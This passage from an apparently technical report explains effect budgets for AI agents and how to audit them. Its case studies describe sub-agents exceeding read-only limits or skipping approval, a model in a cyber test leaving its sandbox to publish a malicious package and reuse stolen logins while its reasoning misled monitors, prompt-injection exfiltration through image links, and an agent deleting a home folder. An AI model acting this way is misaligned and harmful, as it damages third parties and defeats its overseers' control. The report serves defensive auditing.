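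A single impact score would also obscure what the limit permits. A manager can check a 500-dollar limit against a bank statement, but can't tell whether a limit of 0.8 on lost reachability allows the agent to delete a record. If the score replaced the separate entries, an agent could send fewer emails and delete a record while staying within the limit. The vector (20, 500, 0) rules this out because it allows no deletions.

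The measure would be more useful for finding mistakes in signatures than for writing the signatures. If a tool has a declared grade of (0, 0, 0) but calls to it make many states unreachable in a simulation, a developer should check what the tool does. In the archive example, this test could show that the type of `delete_backup` needs to include a state, and the developer could then write the limit in terms of lost files.

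## Testing a budget against known failures

A type checker takes the list of effects and the tool signatures as given, so it can't detect errors in either. Anyone judging whether a budget will hold must check them for mistakes and also look for effects that bypass the tools.

### An audit in four steps

Before looking at the tools, the auditor lists the effects the shop would regret. A list based on the tools would contain emails, dollars and deletions. Starting from possible harm adds effects such as a customer's address reaching a stranger, a promise the shop can't keep, and temporary files filling the server.

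The second step is to find effects that have no grade. The auditor draws a table with a column for each effect and a row for everything that can act, then fills each cell with a number and a reason to believe it. Besides the tools, the rows should include sub-agents, the application that displays the agent's replies, and the machine's own network connection. An empty cell means the budget doesn't cover that effect for that row. A server's description of a tool as read-only is a weak reason to enter a zero. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents an approval mode that trusts such descriptions, and calls this a deliberate trade-off in a beta version.

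Next, the auditor assumes that a signature is wrong and computes the total again. Shi and colleagues sort undeclared side effects into three kinds that the auditor can try: heavy use of resources, changes to stored data or settings, and data sent elsewhere. In their examples, a tool described as searching local files by name might first index the entire disk, give every user of the machine full access to the folder, or upload the search term.

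A short calculation shows which mistakes matter most. Suppose that in one entry the limit is L, the program's bound is t, and the program calls a tool k times. If only that tool's signature is wrong, the true figure can exceed the declared one by at most

(L − t)/k

per call before the program can break the budget. Take a program with twelve lookups, twelve emails and ten refunds. Its bound is (12, 500, 0) and the budget is (20, 500, 0), which leaves these margins:

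| Tool | Calls | Emails per call | Dollars per call | Deletions per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 12 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| `send_email` | 12 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| `refund` | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

All the email margins are below 1, so one undeclared email per call from any of the three tools would break the budget. A program for four orders, with a bound of (4, 200, 0), would stay within budget even with four undeclared emails per call and a refund cap that was wrong by 75 dollars. The margin for deletions is zero in a program of any size, so the auditor should first check whether any of these tools can delete something.

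The last step is to run the program and compare the predicted totals with logged ones. The log has to come from outside the agent, such as the mail provider's records or a bank statement. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a set of security tests for tool servers, lists incomplete audit logs among the common mistakes and warns that such faults are hard to diagnose from the agent's own account. If the mail provider recorded 22 messages where the checker allowed 12, something sent ten more. A second run with twelve emails and three refunds would help find the cause. If the provider then records 15 messages, the excess matches the number of refunds in both runs, and the payment company's receipts are the likely source.

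Matching totals don't prove that the signatures are sound. The company might send receipts only for refunds above 40 dollars, and the test runs might not have included such a refund. Wei and Xiong also propose measuring how many effects outside the grant a task carried out and what share of the permitted effects it used. A low share suggests that the grant is wider than the job needs. They haven't yet tested these measures at scale.

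### A read-only review that saved an image

Tan and colleagues motivate ETAS with four incidents, each of which happened despite a restriction that somebody was relying on. None of the systems involved used graded types, so we have to infer from the reports what a budget would have done.

In the first incident, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked a sub-agent to review proposed changes without altering anything. The sub-agent called the image generator and saved an unrelated picture outside the repository, the folder that holds the project. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Image Generation in Codex CLI* that the tool saves by default to its own folder in the user's home directory. It is less clear why the sub-agent generated a picture. The user suspected a prompt injection or a corrupted tool call, while a contributor to the project attributed it to the model's behaviour.

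The incident left one stray file, which a check of the repository would have missed. A limit of zero files written would have stopped the image only if the limit covered the whole machine and the image generator's signature included the saved file. A developer who thinks of the tool as returning a picture could easily leave that file out of the signature. Because the sub-agent made an ordinary tool call, the refusal would have come at that call, not before the review began.

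An allowlist depends less on foresight. The reviewer in ETAS's example can only query the model and read the repository. That restriction would have blocked the image even if nobody had anticipated it.

### A preview that changed the files

Aider is a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. In 2024 a user wanted to review a patch (a list of proposed changes) before applying it. The user reported that the option for showing changes also modified the files, and that adding the dry-run option produced no patch. Tan and colleagues class this as a design limitation and note that a maintainer discussed a workaround in which aider edits a temporary copy of the project.

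A limit of zero writes would have rejected the first option before any file changed, but the user would still have had no patch. The remedy is to separate the two jobs in the tools' types. Counting only file writes, they might be:

```
propose : Request → T[0] Patch
apply   : Patch   → T[n] ()        # n = files in the patch
```

A program limited to zero writes can then call `propose` and return the patch, provided that `propose` can work out the changes without writing anything. If `propose` edits a temporary copy, as in the workaround, the budget has to count writes to the copy separately from writes to the project. Otherwise, the zero-write limit would forbid the safe preview along with the edit.

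### A sub-agent that skipped approval

Goose is an open-source agent that can ask its user before it runs a sensitive tool. In the reported case, the user had turned on this approval setting, but a sub-agent started in automatic mode and ran such a tool without asking. A maintainer acknowledged the bug. According to goose's *Subagents* documentation page, sub-agents are disabled in the approval modes, so an auditor who read only the documentation would have found no problem.

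The rule "no sensitive tool before an approval" would have stopped the call if it had covered the parent and the sub-agent as one sequence. If both were typed programs, the compiler would append the sub-agent's actions to the parent's and reject the combination before either ran. For agents that choose one call at a time, the tool itself has to refuse a call that arrives without an approval. Both methods assume that the sub-agent can reach the tool only through the checked route and can't start with looser settings of its own.

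Other software has a similar gap. LangChain warns that the parent's automatic review doesn't cover what delegated sub-agents do. The rule also needs a correct list of sensitive tools. *Goose Permission Modes*, an older guide from Block, the company that created goose, describes the sorting of tools into reads and writes as best-effort. A write tool misclassified as a read would run without approval even if every sub-agent inherited the setting.

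### A test environment with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

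In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a Python package missing from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It registered an email address and a PyPI account, then published a malicious package under that name. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to reach the company's database.

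This test needed a budget of zero connections to anything outside the exercise. A type check could easily have missed the breach, because everyone involved believed that the environment was sealed. A developer would have declared zero outside connections for the command-running tool, and the checker would have accepted the program based on that false signature. A working firewall would have blocked the model's first outside connection. Anthropic also concluded in a later assessment that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

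Even a spending limit of zero dollars would not have stopped the model from publishing the package. The model tried and failed to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account, and then found a free email provider.

The audit could have caught the fault at two points. Before the test, trying a wrong signature means asking what happens if the sandbox leaks, then attempting to reach an outside address. Anthropic lists checking all internet access paths as one measure that could have prevented the incidents. After the test, comparing the network log with the predicted total of zero would have exposed the breach. Anthropic found it only in July, when it reviewed about 141,000 runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in runs that this review had missed.

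The model's account would have misled the auditor. The model repeatedly wrote that the environment was a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation and judged the reasoning biased. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These would have missed the incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

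### Six ways a budget can fail

These cases and the earlier ones fall into six groups according to how the failure shows.

| How the failure shows | Best available remedy | Do types help? |
|---|---|---|
| An effect that nobody declared | a sandbox that blocks outside effects by default | only after someone adds the effect to a signature |
| A general-purpose tool | a narrower tool, or a sandbox if the job needs a shell | they can exclude the tool but can't make it safe |
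| Harm in the content of a permitted message | fixed templates, with human review of other messages | with secrecy, but not with truth |
| Permitted actions that add up to harm | a runtime meter that carries over between tasks | yes, within one program |
| Consequences after the program ends | human review before the action | they can count the action but not what follows |
| Useful work refused | a tool with a tighter signature, or a runtime meter | more exact types help, but types also cause the problem |

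Undeclared effects can come from software that nobody thinks of as a tool. Rapid7, a security company, describes a flaw in the Codex desktop app for macOS, which loaded remote images that appeared in the model's replies. An attacker could plant instructions that made the model write an image address containing a secret. The app would then send the secret to the attacker's server by fetching the image. Rapid7 knows of no real attack that used the flaw. Under a budget, a program that only returned this text would have grade zero, because the leak would happen when the app displayed it. Blocking remote images closes this route, and a firewall around the whole app also covers routes that nobody has found yet.

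A shell can run any command, so its only sound signature is "anything", which no finite budget allows. OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this mostly happened when Codex ran with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that names the user's home folder, at a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A command that deletes `$HOME` has the same text whether `$HOME` points to the temporary folder or the real one, so checking the text can't show which folder will be deleted. A sandbox that allows writes only in the project folder would have protected files outside it.

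Two narrow tools can also be combined to act as a shell. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security analysis of more than 10,000 MCP servers, concludes that reviewers must examine chains of tools as well as single ones. One of its demonstrations gets around a restriction by writing a file and then executing it. If an agent can write a script, any tool that runs scripts must have the signature "anything", even if the tool's developer expected it to run only the project's own code.

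Content is harder to limit than the number of messages. An email that promises a customer 500 dollars has the same grade as one that promises 50. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to post a script on a public website to get help with debugging. A classifier, a model that reviews the agent's proposed actions, blocks this because the user might consider the script confidential. For the refund agent, a tool that takes an order number and sends a fixed text would remove most of the risk. Types can keep a bank account number out of a message, as the wrapper in TACIT does, but they can't verify that the parcel was late.

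Human review works only if people pay attention. Odersky and colleagues note that users tire of frequent confirmation requests and then tend to ignore them. Approving all twelve emails and ten refunds in a batch would take a supervisor 22 decisions. With templates and the 50-dollar cap, the supervisor could review only the emails with free text. The shop should also test what happens if nobody answers a request. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports destructive tools that fail open, meaning they go ahead without confirmation.

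Graded types are best suited to failures where individually permitted actions add up to harm, provided that the harm is a total and the actions are in one program. When spending is spread over several tasks, a meter must carry the total from one task to the next. Wei and Xiong propose testing this with a series of 5-dollar tasks and an overall budget of 50 dollars. The system passes if it refuses the eleventh task.

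A budget can't prevent some harmful combinations of actions because they have no total to limit. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent can read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another. Preventing this requires types or labels that track the data. Preventing an agent from deleting the second of two backups requires a grade that includes the state.

A bound on what a program does can't cover the consequences after the program ends. A type could have counted the upload to PyPI as one publication, but not the 15 systems that ran the package afterwards. PyPI's security software removed the package within about an hour, after those systems had already run it. Wei and Xiong accept the same limit for information, since revoking an agent's authority doesn't recall what it has already sent. For actions like these, the budget should be zero until a person has approved the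 particular package or message. A program that schedules a job or starts another agent is easier to handle, because the checker can include the grade of the new job or agent before it starts.

Refusing useful work is also a failure, and the checker's rejection of safe loops is only one cause. Anthropic's classifier blocks an agent that retries a failed deployment with a flag that skips the safety check. Skipping the check could damage systems that other people use, but it could also be what the user wants if the check is broken. It is better to leave that decision to a person who knows the system than to encode it in a type.

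Refusals don't appear in a log of completed actions, so the auditor needs a separate record of them. For each rejected program, the shop can use the actual prices to work out what the program would have cost. If programs with a bound of 600 dollars would regularly have cost 360, the shop can safely replace the fixed charge of 50 dollars per refund with the real price, or leave the dollar limit to a runtime meter. Raising the budget to 600 would also let the programs through, but it would allow the agent to spend the extra 100 dollars.
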